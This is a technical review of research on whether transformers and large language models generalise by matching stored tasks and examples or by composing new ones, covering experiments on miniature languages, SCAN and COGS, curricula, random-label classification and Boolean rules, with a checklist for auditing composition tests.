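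Better coverage can sometimes fix a failure that looks like a limit of the architecture. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The model had to output the year Barack's wife was born without first writing "Michelle". It learned to combine facts that appeared in combinations during training, but its accuracy was near zero on facts that had appeared only on their own.

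Venuto and Venuto then showed the network every fact a second time, with a placeholder in front to move the fact to the position it would have as the second step. After long training, the network could combine the isolated facts too. This worked only if the other facts also appeared in the new format, which presumably tied that format to the combinations the network had already learned. The test used new facts in a familiar kind of two-step question, not new chains of functions, so it doesn't contradict the 0 per cent on bijections. It does show that a standard transformer can fail at composition in a single pass because of how its training data present the parts.

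### The same effect in a code benchmark

Pruthi and colleagues also looked for composition equivalence in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. In one of its tests, a model must predict a program's output from its code and input. The benchmark includes several programs for each problem, which are loosely equivalent chains because they compute the same function in different ways.

The researchers chose nine problems with six programs each and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100,000 examples of output prediction. The fine-tuning data included four of the six programs for none, five or all of the nine problems. The researchers then tested the model on programs it hadn't seen. Fine-tuning helped a lot when the data included other programs for the same problem, and very little otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings made no difference, so the model wasn't just using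 the name to recognise the problem.

This fits the results from the small networks, but it isolates the cause less well. The programs for one problem sometimes used different libraries and had little structure in common, and the researchers couldn't control their length or the coverage of their parts. The model improved on at least one problem without any equivalent programs in the data, so Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence is the only cause. They infer from the model's score before fine-tuning that pretraining hadn't already taught it this task, which is indirect evidence. The model also had to answer directly, so the study doesn't show how well it would have traced the programs step by step.

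### Auditing a test of in-context learning

Tests of in-context learning can contain the same kind of duplicate. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the product of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ was one, because it is a rescaled version of a wave seen in training.

Different parameters can also give the same function in Lee and colleagues' nested exponentials, $b^{a^x} \bmod 59$. When $b$ is 4, $a=2$ and $a=31$ give the same function of $x$, because the powers of 4 modulo 59 repeat every 29 steps and 31 − 2 = 29. If the range of $a$ includes both, a random split of the pairs $(a,b)$ could put one pair in training and the other in the test.

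It would be a mistake, though, to apply the 1 per cent threshold to every test. Any two of He and colleagues' modular tasks, $z = ax + by \bmod 29$, agree on 3.4 per cent of inputs, which is no better than guessing. The reason is that two different tasks $(a,b)$ and $(a',b')$ agree on an input only when

$$(a-a')\,x + (b-b')\,y = 0 \bmod 29 .$$

If $b$ and $b'$ differ, exactly one $y$ satisfies the equation for each of the 29 values of $x$, because 29 is prime. If $b$ and $b'$ are the same, then $a$ and $a'$ must differ, so $x$ must be 0 and $y$ can be anything. Either way, exactly 29 of the 841 inputs satisfy the equation.

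A 1 per cent threshold would therefore link all 841 tasks into a single class, and every held-out task would count as a duplicate of a training task. The threshold makes sense for Pruthi and colleagues' bijections because two unrelated six-letter strings almost never match by chance, but it is too low when the answer is one of 29 numbers.

A better criterion is how well the network could do on a held-out task $T$ by applying the most similar training task:

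$$A(T) = \max_{S \in \text{training}} \Pr_x\,[\,S(x) = T(x)\,], \qquad \kappa(T) = \frac{A(T) - c}{1 - c},$$

where $c$ is the agreement expected by chance. An exact duplicate has $\kappa = 1$. In the modular tasks, $A(T)$ and $c$ are both 1/29, so $\kappa = 0$ for every held-out task. The network's accuracy on $T$ should then be well above $A(T)$ before anyone credits it with more than task matching.

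This criterion also avoids linking two tasks just because each overlaps with a third. If task A agrees with B on a few inputs and B agrees with C on a few others, A and C may have nothing in common. The outputs of ordinary linear functions rarely match exactly, so the equivalent measure for them is the error of the closest training task, which Goddard and colleagues calculated.

A network could also use the examples in the prompt to pick a different training task for each query. Suppose the prompt shows that (1,2) gives 13 and the query is (2,4). Any training task that fits the example returns 26, which is correct even if the task is wrong for most other inputs. With several hundred training tasks, almost every example has at least one that fits it. This strategy can therefore answer the same queries as rescaling a single example. The error maps from He and colleagues leave out those queries,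 so this objection doesn't weaken their evidence for combining examples either.

### The coverage principle

Pruthi and colleagues compare whole chains. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, compare parts of the input within one fixed task. Suppose a network has seen these three examples:

A B E → P, C D E → P, A B F → Q

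The fragments AB and CD give the same result in the context of E. If the network treats them as interchangeable, it can infer that CDF should give Q. Chang and colleagues call two fragments *functionally equivalent* if they share at least $k$ contexts in training and agree in all of them. An input is *covered* if a series of swaps between equivalent fragments connects it to a training example. The coverage principle is that a network that relies only on these swaps can't generalise reliably to uncovered inputs.

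The experiments used two-step tasks $f_2(f_1(x_1,x_2),x_3)$, where both functions were random tables. With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples were enough to cover every test input whose individual steps had occurred in training, if one shared context counts as enough evidence, but the networks needed about 20,000. They became accurate sooner on inputs with more shared contexts.

Chang and colleagues also prove how much data such a learner needs. For $n$ symbols, the number of examples grows roughly as

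$$N \sim n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k} .$$

For $k=2$ the exponent is 2.25, and the measured value was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as much data. Increasing the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters barely changed the exponent. Writing out the steps lowered it from 2.58 to 1.76 in a three-step task, so doubling the symbols required about 3.4 times as much data instead of six times.

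In a task where $x_2$ affects both steps, AB and CD may lead to the same intermediate result and still not be interchangeable, because the second step also depends on whether $x_2$ is B or D. Without written steps, networks failed to generalise fully on this task even when training included nearly all possible combinations. With written steps they did better, but still not perfectly.

The main objection is that no learner could have inferred the answers to the uncovered test inputs, because each required at least one random table entry that never occurred in training. Chance accuracy on these inputs therefore doesn't show a limit of transformers. Chang and colleagues themselves note that a network could generalize further by using a property of a function, such as $a+b = b+a$, or by reusing one operation in several places.

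Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) found that small transformers used the same internal module to add numbers whether the numbers were given directly or through variables. The networks also handled combinations of variables and numbers that were absent from training. Ordinary arithmetic and language have many such regularities that a network could reuse, so we can use coverage to determine how well a network can generalize by substitution alone, but not how well a transformer can generalize.

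### Written steps outside the training distribution

The success of step-by-step networks seems to conflict with Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, who conclude that written reasoning is brittle outside the training distribution. They trained transformers from scratch on chains of two operations, with the intermediate string written out. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, "move" takes the first letter to the end of the string, and "reverse" writes it backwards. The table shows how often the intermediate string and the final answer were exactly right on an unseen chain:

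| Training chains | Test chain | Correct step | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–move | move–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| move–reverse | reverse–move | 0% | 0% |
| rotate–rotate, rotate–move, move–rotate | move–move | 100% | 0.01% |

Composition equivalence predicts the first two rows. For the input APPL, rotate–move gives NCCY and then CCYN, while move–rotate gives PPLA and then CCYN. A network that carries out the familiar chain instead of the requested one therefore writes the wrong intermediate step but still gets the right final answer. The order of move and reverse does affect the result. Move–reverse turns APPL into ALPP, while reverse–move turns it into PPAL, so making the same substitution gives the wrong answer.

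The failure in the third row seems to come from a gap in the training data. In training, "rotate" always followed an initial "move", so the network never had to use the second name after "move" and may not have learned to.

Zhao and colleagues interpret right answers with wrong steps as a sign that the networks match patterns, and that seems correct for the networks they tested. Their results are weaker support for a general conclusion about transformers, because no test in the table used more than three training chains, whereas Ramesh and colleagues' networks generalised to thousands of chains after training on 30 to 100. Zhao and colleagues also found that adding about 0.015 per cent of the unseen chains to the training data quickly fixed the failures.

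Their theorem doesn't support the general conclusion either. It bounds the test error by the training error plus $2B\Delta$ and a small correction, where $B$ is the largest possible error and $\Delta$ is the distance between the training and test distributions. If the test contains only unseen chains, the distributions don't overlap and $\Delta$ is 1. The bound is then above $2B$, so any network satisfies it.

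In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a network with about 600,000 parameters is too small to be evidence about large reasoning models. He also argues that the task is computation and not reasoning, because the network never has to choose between approaches or notice its mistakes. The objection about size has weakened somewhat, since Zhao and colleagues report similar trends for networks of up to 3 billion parameters and for fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion. The other objection still holds, because following a fixed list of operations is a reasonable test of composition but doesn't test the checking and backtracking that reasoning models rely on.

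### A checklist for tests of composition

1. Check whether any held-out combination computes the same function as a training task. Look for identities, operations that can swap places, and algebraic coincidences.
2. Calculate how accurate the most similar training task would be on each held-out task, and compare this with chance and with the network's score.
3. If the prompt contains examples, also calculate how many queries a single example would settle.
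4. Report accuracy on held-out combinations separately from accuracy on training combinations.
5. Make sure that every component occurs in training in each position where the test uses it, with a variety of neighbours. If the aim is to test gaps in coverage, vary them separately from the novelty of the function.
6. Train on enough combinations that ignoring part of the prompt would lead to errors in training.
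7. Where the network writes out its steps, score the steps as well as the answer.

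## Invented languages and graded lessons: training a model to combine the examples it is shown

In the chains of named functions, "sort" meant the same thing in every prompt, so a network could store its meaning in the weights. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, prevented this by training a transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 episodes, each with its own miniature language. A word might stand for red in one episode and for "repeat three times" in the next, so the network had to infer each word's meaning from the in-context examples.

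They call the method meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning means training a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. The method responds to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and that nothing about neural networks explains why the two abilities should go together.

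### One miniature language

Every language has four words for colours and three function words that repeat or rearrange colours. The table shows the language from Lake and Baroni's main test, with its 14 in-context examples grouped by what they demonstrate. The network receives the examples and the query as one string.

| What the examples show | In-context examples |
|---|---|
| Colour words | dax → yellow; fep → red; blicket → pink; gazzer → green |
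| "Wif" | dax wif → yellow yellow yellow; blicket wif → pink pink pink |
| "Zup" | blicket zup fep → pink red pink; fep zup dax → red yellow red |
| "Kiki" | blicket kiki fep → red pink; dax kiki blicket → pink yellow |
| Two function words | blicket wif kiki fep → red pink pink pink; blicket kiki fep wif → red red red pink; fep kiki dax zup blicket → yellow pink yellow red; fep zup dax kiki blicket → pink red yellow red |

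"Gazzer" appears in only one example, on its own, and that is the only example with green in its output. The correct answer to the query "gazzer wif" is green green green, which no single example contains. The "gazzer" example doesn't show what "wif" does, and copying the most similar example, "dax wif", would give yellow. Even the two together aren't quite enough, because "wif" might simply mean "yellow yellow". A further example, such as "blicket wif", rules that out.

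A longer query is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". "Zup" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, and "kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it. The last four examples show that "kiki" applies last. So the left side gives green red green, the right side gives yellow three times, and the swap produces

yellow yellow yellow green red green.

This answer has six colours, while none of the in-context examples has more than four.

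### Accuracy, and the comparison with people

Lake and Baroni gave the same ten queries to 25 people, who could see the examples throughout. They gave exactly the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time. The best of ten trained networks answered every query correctly, and Lake and Baroni report an average of 92.9 per cent across the ten.

The best network scored 82.4 per cent, very close to the human figure, when the researchers sampled from its output probabilities instead of taking its top answer. They had partly trained this similarity in. In 20 per cent of cases, the training target imitated a human mistake, such as translating each word into exactly one colour, and they chose that rate to match human accuracy. The mix of mistakes still differed, with word-by-word translations making up 56 per cent of the network's errors and 24 per cent of people's.

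A network of the same design that learned the 14 examples by changing its weights failed on every query in all ten runs. So the transformer architecture alone doesn't explain the success.

Lake and Baroni also report 95.3 per cent accuracy on 200 other languages that they kept out of training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that 179 of these languages use a set of three function rules that had already occurred together in training under different names. A network could do well on them by recognising a familiar set of rules and working out what each word stands for. This would be a form of task matching, although the network would still have to combine examples to learn those meanings.

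The objection doesn't apply to the language in the table, because Lake and Baroni made sure no training language matched it, even after swapping words and colours.

They then tried the method on two standard benchmarks. In SCAN, the model must turn a command such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice" into a sequence of actions, and in COGS it must turn an English sentence into its logical form. In one SCAN test, "jump" occurs in training only on its own, much like "gazzer". Models trained in the ordinary way got 99.27 per cent of the test commands wrong, while those trained on changing word meanings got 0.22 per cent wrong. On 18 kinds of new word use in COGS, the error rate fell from 6.08 to 0.87 per cent.

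In SCAN, however, only the words for actions and directions changed their meanings between episodes. "Twice", "around" and "after" stayed the same, so the network could store their meanings in its weights. It therefore had less to learn from its examples than in the miniature languages.

It also had a 100 per cent error rate on SCAN commands that needed longer outputs than any in training and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS.

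### Composition in general, or one family of languages?

These failures suggest an objection to the whole approach, which is that a network trained on thousands of small languages may learn to handle that family of languages without learning to compose in general. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020) raised an early form of this objection when it showed that networks can do well on compositional tasks by relying on statistical patterns. As a control, it proposed training on a second set of tasks with similar statistics but without the rules, and comparing the results. Lake and Baroni's comparisons don't include such a control.

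Lake and Baroni accept much of the objection. They say their method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its query looks unlike its examples. They don't expect the method alone to make a standard network generalize to episodes unlike those in training.

The evidence for some wider ability comes from 26 function rules that never occurred in training. One of them turns colours A and B into B B B A B B A B. The networks inferred and applied such rules with over 99 per cent accuracy, so they hadn't merely memorised a list of rules. But all 26 had the same form as the training rules, and the queries applied them only to single colour words, so the result doesn't show much about rules of a different kind.

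Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, looked for the limits more directly. They used the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, so its errors can't come from imitating human mistakes. They kept the language and examples from the main test, generated 100 new queries, and tried each one with every assignment of words and colours. The network was always right on 51 queries, always wrong on 25 and sometimes right on 24.

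The 24 mixed results are the most damaging, because which colour a word stands for shouldn't affect whether the network answers correctly. A network that gets a query wrong every time, by contrast, might have learned a different version of a rule.

One of the mixed queries differs by only one word from a query that Lake and Baroni had used:

| Query | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif | six greens |
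| dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif | green green green yellow green yellow |

The first query is a poor test of word order. If a network wrongly applied "kiki" before "zup", it would still output six greens. In the second query the same mistake gives a wrong answer, which the example "fep zup dax kiki blicket" should have ruled out. The network got the second query right for only 46 per cent of the assignments. Accuracy was 62 per cent when the isolated word stood for green and 16 per cent when it stood for yellow. Brenden Lake suggested shuffling the in-context examples, in case their fixed order was the cause. Shuffling raised overall accuracy to 64 per cent, but accuracy for yellow was still far lower.

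Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed what "wif" meant. In training, every function rule produced between two and eight colours. The network could learn "repeat twice" from its examples, but its accuracy fell as the number of repetitions rose. It couldn't learn "repeat once" or "repeat nine times". Outside the trained range, it couldn't even copy an answer already in the prompt.

The failure at nine might reflect a general difficulty with long outputs, but that is a less convincing explanation for the network's trouble with four. When the researchers retrained it without any rules that produce exactly four colours, it couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times", although it had trained on shorter and longer rules. They didn't give the new tests to people, but it seems very unlikely that someone who understood "three times" and "five times" would fail to understand "four times".

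Woydt and colleagues found a related failure in a language with words for both "twice" and "thrice". The only example with the word for "twice" also contains the word for "thrice", and its output has six colours. The other examples show that the word for "thrice" triples, so the other word must double. The network often treated both words as "thrice", and got 41 per cent of that language's queries right. This language required the network to use one conclusion to reach another, which "gazzer wif" doesn't.

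So the objection holds for this network. Its training taught it to combine examples, since it couldn't otherwise have answered "gazzer wif", but the ability depends heavily on the rules and lengths it practised. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that this needn't count against it as a model of people, because people may also learn to compose over many tasks. That is possible, but testing it would take a much wider range of training tasks.

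*Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends the same training method from strings of words to abstract spatial reasoning. A stricter test would be to train a network on one kind of composition, such as miniature languages, and test it on another, such as spatial puzzles.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that good behaviour wouldn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose 1988 argument was about explaining why certain abilities always occur together. That reading seems right, but the objection matters less here, because whether a model matches or combines examples is a question about what a trained network does.

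### Making lessons from an ordinary dataset

Lake and Baroni needed a generator of languages, or at least a list of which words to swap. Han and Padó (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization*, tried to do without either. They shuffled the examples in an existing dataset and joined up to 50 of them into one sequence. The network had to predict each output from the examples before it. Each new shuffle gives a new set of prompts.

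A network could ignore the earlier examples and memorise the dataset, because the same examples recur in different orders. For SCAN, Han and Padó therefore also trained networks with shuffled labels. If "jump" gives J and "run twice" gives R R in the original dataset, "jump" might give R and "run twice" J J in a shuffled version. The network then has to use the prompt to determine which label goes with which word.

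The commands in the three SCAN tests contain familiar words in combinations as different as possible from those in training. The third dataset, GeoQuery, contains questions for a geographical database. All the networks in the table have the same eight-layer design, and the figures are the percentages of outputs that were entirely correct.

| Training | SCAN 1 | SCAN 2 | SCAN 3 | COGS | GeoQuery |
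|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one example at a time | 21.8 | 25.6 | 19.7 | 51.9 | 37.4 |
| Random orderings | 60.4 | 53.3 | 50.7 | 75.7 | 40.8 |
| Random orderings, shuffled labels | 71.2 | 74.8 | 38.7 | not tested | not tested |

The gains are large on SCAN and COGS and small on GeoQuery, which has only 262 distinct training examples after preprocessing and so is easy to memorise. A transformer that reads its input in both directions had already reached 80 per cent on COGS with ordinary training, so the method isn't the best available there.

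Better scores don't establish that in-context learning caused the improvement. Han and Padó acknowledge that random orderings might simply make memorisation harder and so act as a general safeguard against overfitting. They ran several further tests to find out:

- They varied the number of examples in the prompt at test time. On SCAN, accuracy rose with more examples, as it should if the network uses them. On COGS there was no clear trend except in the networks trained on the longest sequences.
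- They compared networks trained on different sequence lengths while giving them equally many examples at test time. On the first two SCAN tests, networks trained on 25 examples did better than those trained on 10, so the benefit of longer training sequences didn't come only from having more to look at.
- They replaced the examples in the prompt with some from the test set, whose combinations the network had never trained on. Networks with shuffled labels could make use of these, at least for some prompt lengths. Networks without shuffled labels showed no clear benefit, and on the harder tests they gained much less.

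The evidence for in-context learning is therefore good for SCAN with shuffled labels but much weaker for COGS, where the network seems to have relied mainly on what it had memorised. Han and Padó suggest that because the COGS vocabulary is so large, the random examples in a prompt rarely contain the words needed to answer the query.

Even on SCAN, the networks probably didn't learn everything from the prompt. Every prompt came from the same dataset, so the weights could store how commands are put together while the examples supplied the current labels. The networks would then be using knowledge from training as well as combining examples, whereas Lake and Baroni's miniature languages had new function words each time.

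The method also helped GPT-2, a 2019 language model already trained on ordinary text. Its accuracy on the first SCAN test was 84.7 per cent, up from 42.8 with ordinary fine-tuning, and on the second it was 71.5 per cent, up from 49.6.

### Showing the parts before the whole

Han and Padó presented the examples in random order. Lee and colleagues, using the nested exponentials discussed under modular arithmetic, instead showed their networks the parts, $a^x$ and $b^x$, before the compound $b^{a^x}$. The networks could then solve unseen compounds from the parts.

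The researchers also trained linear probes on the networks trained without these lessons. The probes could read the final answer almost perfectly from the last layer of both kinds of network, but the quantities needed to build the compound from its parts were much easier to read in the networks trained on lessons. Training without lessons did not encourage networks to use the parts when answering a compound query.

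Lee and colleagues describe the resulting strategies as a spectrum because of what happened when they changed the lesson plan. Every prompt had 24 examples, which they divided differently between the parts and the compound:

| Examples of $a^x$, $b^x$ and the compound | What the probes found during the compound examples |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 4 | The parts stay readable throughout |
| 8, 8, 8 | The same, but less clearly |
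| 6, 6, 12 and 4, 4, 16 | The parts are readable at the first compound query, then fade |

When a network sees a long run of compound examples, it needs the parts only for the first query. After that, it can learn the compound function directly from those examples, and the probes suggest that it largely does.

The two kinds of network also learned in different orders. Networks trained on the 4-4-16 plan could solve the compound task from many compound examples before they had learned the parts, but they got the first compound query right only after learning the parts. Networks trained on the 10-10-4 plan learned the parts first, and then improved on all the compound queries together.

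The word "spectrum" may overstate what the probes can show. If the probes can only partly read a quantity, the network could be blending two strategies, or using one on some prompts and the other on the rest. An average over prompts looks the same either way. The probe results are also correlational, as Lee and colleagues say. Their test with parts that didn't belong to the compound is better evidence, because changing the parts changed the networks' performance.

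### The order of the examples

People are also sensitive to the order of a lesson. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) takes up an earlier experiment in which participants learned where coloured animals belong on a 5-by-5 grid. The colour determines one coordinate and the animal determines the other. Participants saw the nine combinations in one row and one column, and had to infer the other 16.

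Suppose the examples include these three:

blue alligator → (3,2), red alligator → (1,2), blue lion → (3,5)

A red lion then belongs at (1,5). The first coordinate comes from the red alligator and the second from the blue lion, so no single example gives the answer.

When the row and the column came one after the other, 47 of 58 people generalised to the new combinations, compared with 36 of 60 when the same kinds of examples came in mixed order. Grouping presumably makes it easier to notice that only one thing changes at a time.

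Russin and colleagues trained transformers on 12,000 such grids and then froze the weights. On new grids, the networks were nearly perfect on combinations they hadn't seen when the examples were grouped, and did worse when the examples were mixed. This matches the human result but doesn't explain it, because every training grid had its examples in groups, and the researchers confirmed that this caused the networks' preference.

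GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two older language models with no special training on grids, also did better with grouped examples. Russin and colleagues speculate that this is because ordinary text tends to put related things together. In 2023, Lake and Baroni found a larger effect of order in GPT-4, which answered 58 per cent of their queries correctly when examples and queries ran from the shortest output to the longest, and 14 per cent when the order was random. But sorting the queries reveals something about the length of each answer, so easier learning may not explain the whole difference.

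Order has the opposite effect when a network learns by changing its weights. Transformers that learned the grid this way did better when the examples were mixed than when they were grouped, because training on the second group overwrote what they had learned from the first. They failed on the 16 new combinations in either order.

When a network can learn both from examples in its prompt and by changing its weights, the two kinds of learning compete. If it makes few errors using the prompt, training hardly changes its weights, so it retains little once the examples are gone. When Russin and colleagues blocked part of the network's attention to the examples, it generalised less well at first but retained more afterwards. They note a similar trade-off in people, who learn more slowly when they have more to keep in mind but remember better later.

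A final variation shows what kind of combining the networks had learned. Russin and colleagues rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that colour and animal each affect both coordinates. The frozen networks failed on it, and both language models did much worse. The researchers describe this version as lacking a simple rule, but there is one. Up to scaling, the rotation replaces $(x,y)$ with $(x+y,\ y-x)$, so the three examples become

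blue alligator → (5,−1), red alligator → (3,1), blue lion → (8,2).

Adding the last two positions and subtracting the first gives (6,4), where the red lion belongs. The same calculation works on the original grid, so a network that had learned it could have solved both versions if it could handle the new range of coordinates. The trained networks had probably learned instead to take one coordinate from each of two examples, which was all their training grids required.

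## Pretrained language models: selecting a known task or assembling a new one

Nobody can be certain which tasks are new to a pretrained language model. Goddard and colleagues could calculate the error of the closest training task because they had generated every training task. Most developers of large language models don't publish their training text, and even published text is hard to check for tasks. A search can find a particular sentence, but the passages that help a model learn to classify reviews might number in the millions and share no wording.

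Researchers therefore can't verify that a task is unseen, or measure its distance from the nearest training example. They have several ways round this:

- They draw a rule at random from a set so large that the training text is unlikely to contain it.
- They keep a familiar task but replace its labels with unrelated words.
- They compare the model with a nearest-neighbour rule that uses only the examples in the prompt.
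- They build prompts for which copying the closest example and combining several examples give different answers.

If the labels are new, the model can't have stored the whole task, but it may have stored the other parts. A comparison with nearest neighbours tests whether the model matches examples, but doesn't test whether it matches tasks.

### Three hypotheses

Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, set three hypotheses against each other. (This is a different group from the one that proved the nearest-neighbour theorem.)

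1. Task selection: the examples show the model which of its training tasks to apply.
2. Meta-learning: the model acquired a learning algorithm in training and runs it on the examples.
3. Structured task selection: the examples show the model which *sequence* of training tasks to apply, and the sequence may be new.

These correspond to task matching, a general procedure and recombining tasks. Example matching isn't on the list, which turns out to matter.

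The experiments used LLaMA 2 models from 2023, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To test task selection, Li and colleagues took two datasets of reviews labelled by sentiment and one of news stories labelled by topic, and replaced each label with a random token, so every negative review might be labelled "bar". The training text almost certainly contains no such task, so a model that can only select stored tasks should do no better than guessing.

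With only a few examples, the largest model scored close to chance. With more, its score rose above 80 per cent, and on two of the three datasets it matched its score on the normal labels. Even the smallest model scored well above chance with 32 examples. The scores are macro F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the classes.

To test meta-learning, the researchers kept the labels and changed the texts instead. A fixed rule turned each text into unrelated text, so "cold movie" might become "lorem ipsum". The new texts still contained enough information to predict the labels. As a check, the researchers trained logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on token counts from the same examples.

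| Method | Average score on the three datasets |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B, random labels | above 80% |
| Logistic regression, altered texts | about 50% |
| Random guessing | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 70B, altered texts | at or below chance |

Filling the model's entire prompt with examples of altered texts didn't help.

Another experiment removed the classification step. The prompt contained only label words paired with random tokens, such as "negative → bar", including the query's own pair. Over 500 random mappings with 32 examples each, LLaMA 2 70B averaged 92.7 per cent on the sentiment labels and 93.8 per cent on the news topics, but only 59.8 per cent on DBpedia, a dataset with 14 categories. Linear regression on the model's own token vectors scored at least 99.9 per cent on all of them.

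### What these experiments rule out

The random labels rule out the simplest form of task selection. But as in Song and colleagues' test with arbitrary symbols, a model could succeed by copying the label of a similar example, without using a general procedure or combining stored tasks in a new sequence.

The results on altered texts are good evidence against a learning algorithm that works on any input, but weaker evidence against one that works only on meaningful text. LLaMA's measure of similarity presumably depends on what words mean, which the alteration destroys, while logistic regression on token counts doesn't use meaning at all. The same reasoning could also explain why Llama-3-8B fails to learn a linear rule on random vectors.

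The below-chance scores also don't show that the model learned something false. A model that gave every review the same label would score 33 per cent on a two-class dataset, and random guessing would score 50.

Li and colleagues also argue against meta-learning because LLaMA's scores on the 500 DBpedia mappings didn't correlate with those of linear regression. This is uninformative, because linear regression got almost every mapping right, so its scores varied too little to correlate with anything. The gap between LLaMA's 59.8 per cent and linear regression's 99.9 per cent is more informative, as it suggests that LLaMA wasn't running an accurate linear regression on its token vectors. As the researchers point out, the gap also counts against the idea that induction heads can copy any pattern, since the answer was already in the prompt.

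### The evidence for recombining stored tasks

Li and colleagues favour the third hypothesis. On their account, a model that labels a negative review "bar" first classifies the review as negative and then maps "negative" to "bar".

If so, the model should do better on the whole task when the mapping is easier for it to learn in isolation. Across the 500 mappings, the two scores correlated modestly (0.32 to 0.42, depending on the dataset). But this could also be because some tokens are hard for the model to produce as labels in any prompt, which would lower both scores.

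The researchers also replaced the random mappings with ones that the model had probably met in training:

| New word for each label | Sentiment | News topics | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.2% | 93.8% | 59.8% |
| Antonym | 97.0% | 99.9% | 84.5% |
| Related keyword | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.3% |
| Synonym | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.8% |

Familiar mappings are clearly easier. That fits the third hypothesis, but almost any learner with relevant prior knowledge would show the same pattern.

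Random mappings are a harder problem for the hypothesis, because a model that can only combine tasks it knows shouldn't be able to learn that "negative" goes with "bar". Li and colleagues reply that a chain of familiar steps can look random. For example, two synonym steps lead from "company" to "firm" to "adamant". Longer chains led from "positive" to "tang" and from "negative" to "or". LLaMA learned many such mappings well, but did worse as the chains got longer.

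This shows that the chains exist, but not that the model follows them. The first and last words of longer chains are also less closely related, which could explain the decline by itself. And if synonyms can connect almost any two words, almost every mapping counts as a sequence of known tasks, so the hypothesis rules out very little. Better evidence would come from the model's internal activity. If "firm" were detectable there while the model turned "company" into "adamant", and removing it changed the answer, the model would be using the chain.

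Li and colleagues call their account of the third hypothesis tentative and warn that the results may not hold for larger models such as GPT-4. Their strongest finding is probably the contrast between altered labels and altered texts. LLaMA 2 could attach new labels to distinctions it had already learned but failed when it had to learn a new distinction.

### Random logical rules

A rule on strings of bits doesn't depend on the meaning of words. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, gave such rules to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B. One kind of rule was the conjunction, which outputs 1 only if certain bits have certain values. Suppose the rule is that the first two bits must both be 1, and the prompt includes

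1111 → 1 and 0100 → 0.

For the query 1011, the nearest example is 1111, which differs in one bit, so the nearest-neighbour method returns 1, but the correct answer is 0. A model that had learned the underlying rule from enough examples would outperform nearest neighbours on queries like this.

All three models did at least as well as nearest neighbours on strings of up to seven bits. On 15-bit strings, GPT-4 was slightly better than nearest neighbours and clearly better than the other two models.

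Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that the models must have learned from the examples, because there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions of seven bits. But they tested only two families of function. In a conjunction each bit must be 1, must be 0 or doesn't matter, so there are just 3⁷ = 2,187 conjunctions of seven bits. Conditions joined by "and" are also common in computer code, so this kind of rule was not new to the models, even though the exact prompts surely were.

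Short strings also make copying too easy. If all strings are equally likely, about 80 per cent of five-bit queries and 32 per cent of seven-bit queries will already have appeared among 50 examples. With 15 bits and 100 examples, the figure is 0.3 per cent. The 15-bit test is therefore much more informative than the others, and GPT-4's advantage on it was small.

The researchers found direct evidence of matching in GPT-2, a much older model. They froze its weights and trained only new input and output layers, so that it could read each bit string as a single item. When the correct answer was the label of the nearest earlier example, GPT-2 answered almost perfectly, and some of its attention heads attended to that label. A network of the same size with random frozen weights did little better than chance. Training on text had therefore given GPT-2 circuits that could match examples by similarity.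 On conjunctions, GPT-2 did better than a nearest-neighbour method but far worse than a transformer trained fully on the task.

The paper's fully trained transformers could do more than match the nearest example. On conjunctions of 28 bits, they were always right after 70 examples, compared with 81 per cent for nearest neighbours. They failed on parity rules, which depend on whether an odd number of chosen bits are 1. When two of ten bits mattered, they scored 54 per cent, against 82 for nearest neighbours. But transformers solved parity rules perfectly when they had trained on prompts that began with a "teaching sequence", a short list of examples that only one rule in the family fits. These transformers must have combined examples, since it usually takes the whole list to identify the rule.

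### How close are language models to simple classifiers?

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, made a similar comparison on ordinary text. They trained simple classifiers on the examples in the prompt and compared them with three language models on six datasets. The language models behaved more like nearest-neighbour classifiers than like logistic regression. But when the examples had little relevance to the query, the language models did better than both, probably because they could use knowledge from training.

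Similar behaviour is only weak evidence of a similar method, because two accurate classifiers will agree on most queries however they work. The low-relevance prompts are more useful because they show that matching within the prompt isn't the whole explanation.

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, ran a much larger study, with 1.89 million predictions for each of four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. The nine tasks used artificial symbols as far as possible, so that the models had to learn from the prompt. In the reversal task, for instance, the model had to decide whether the second half of a string was the first half backwards.

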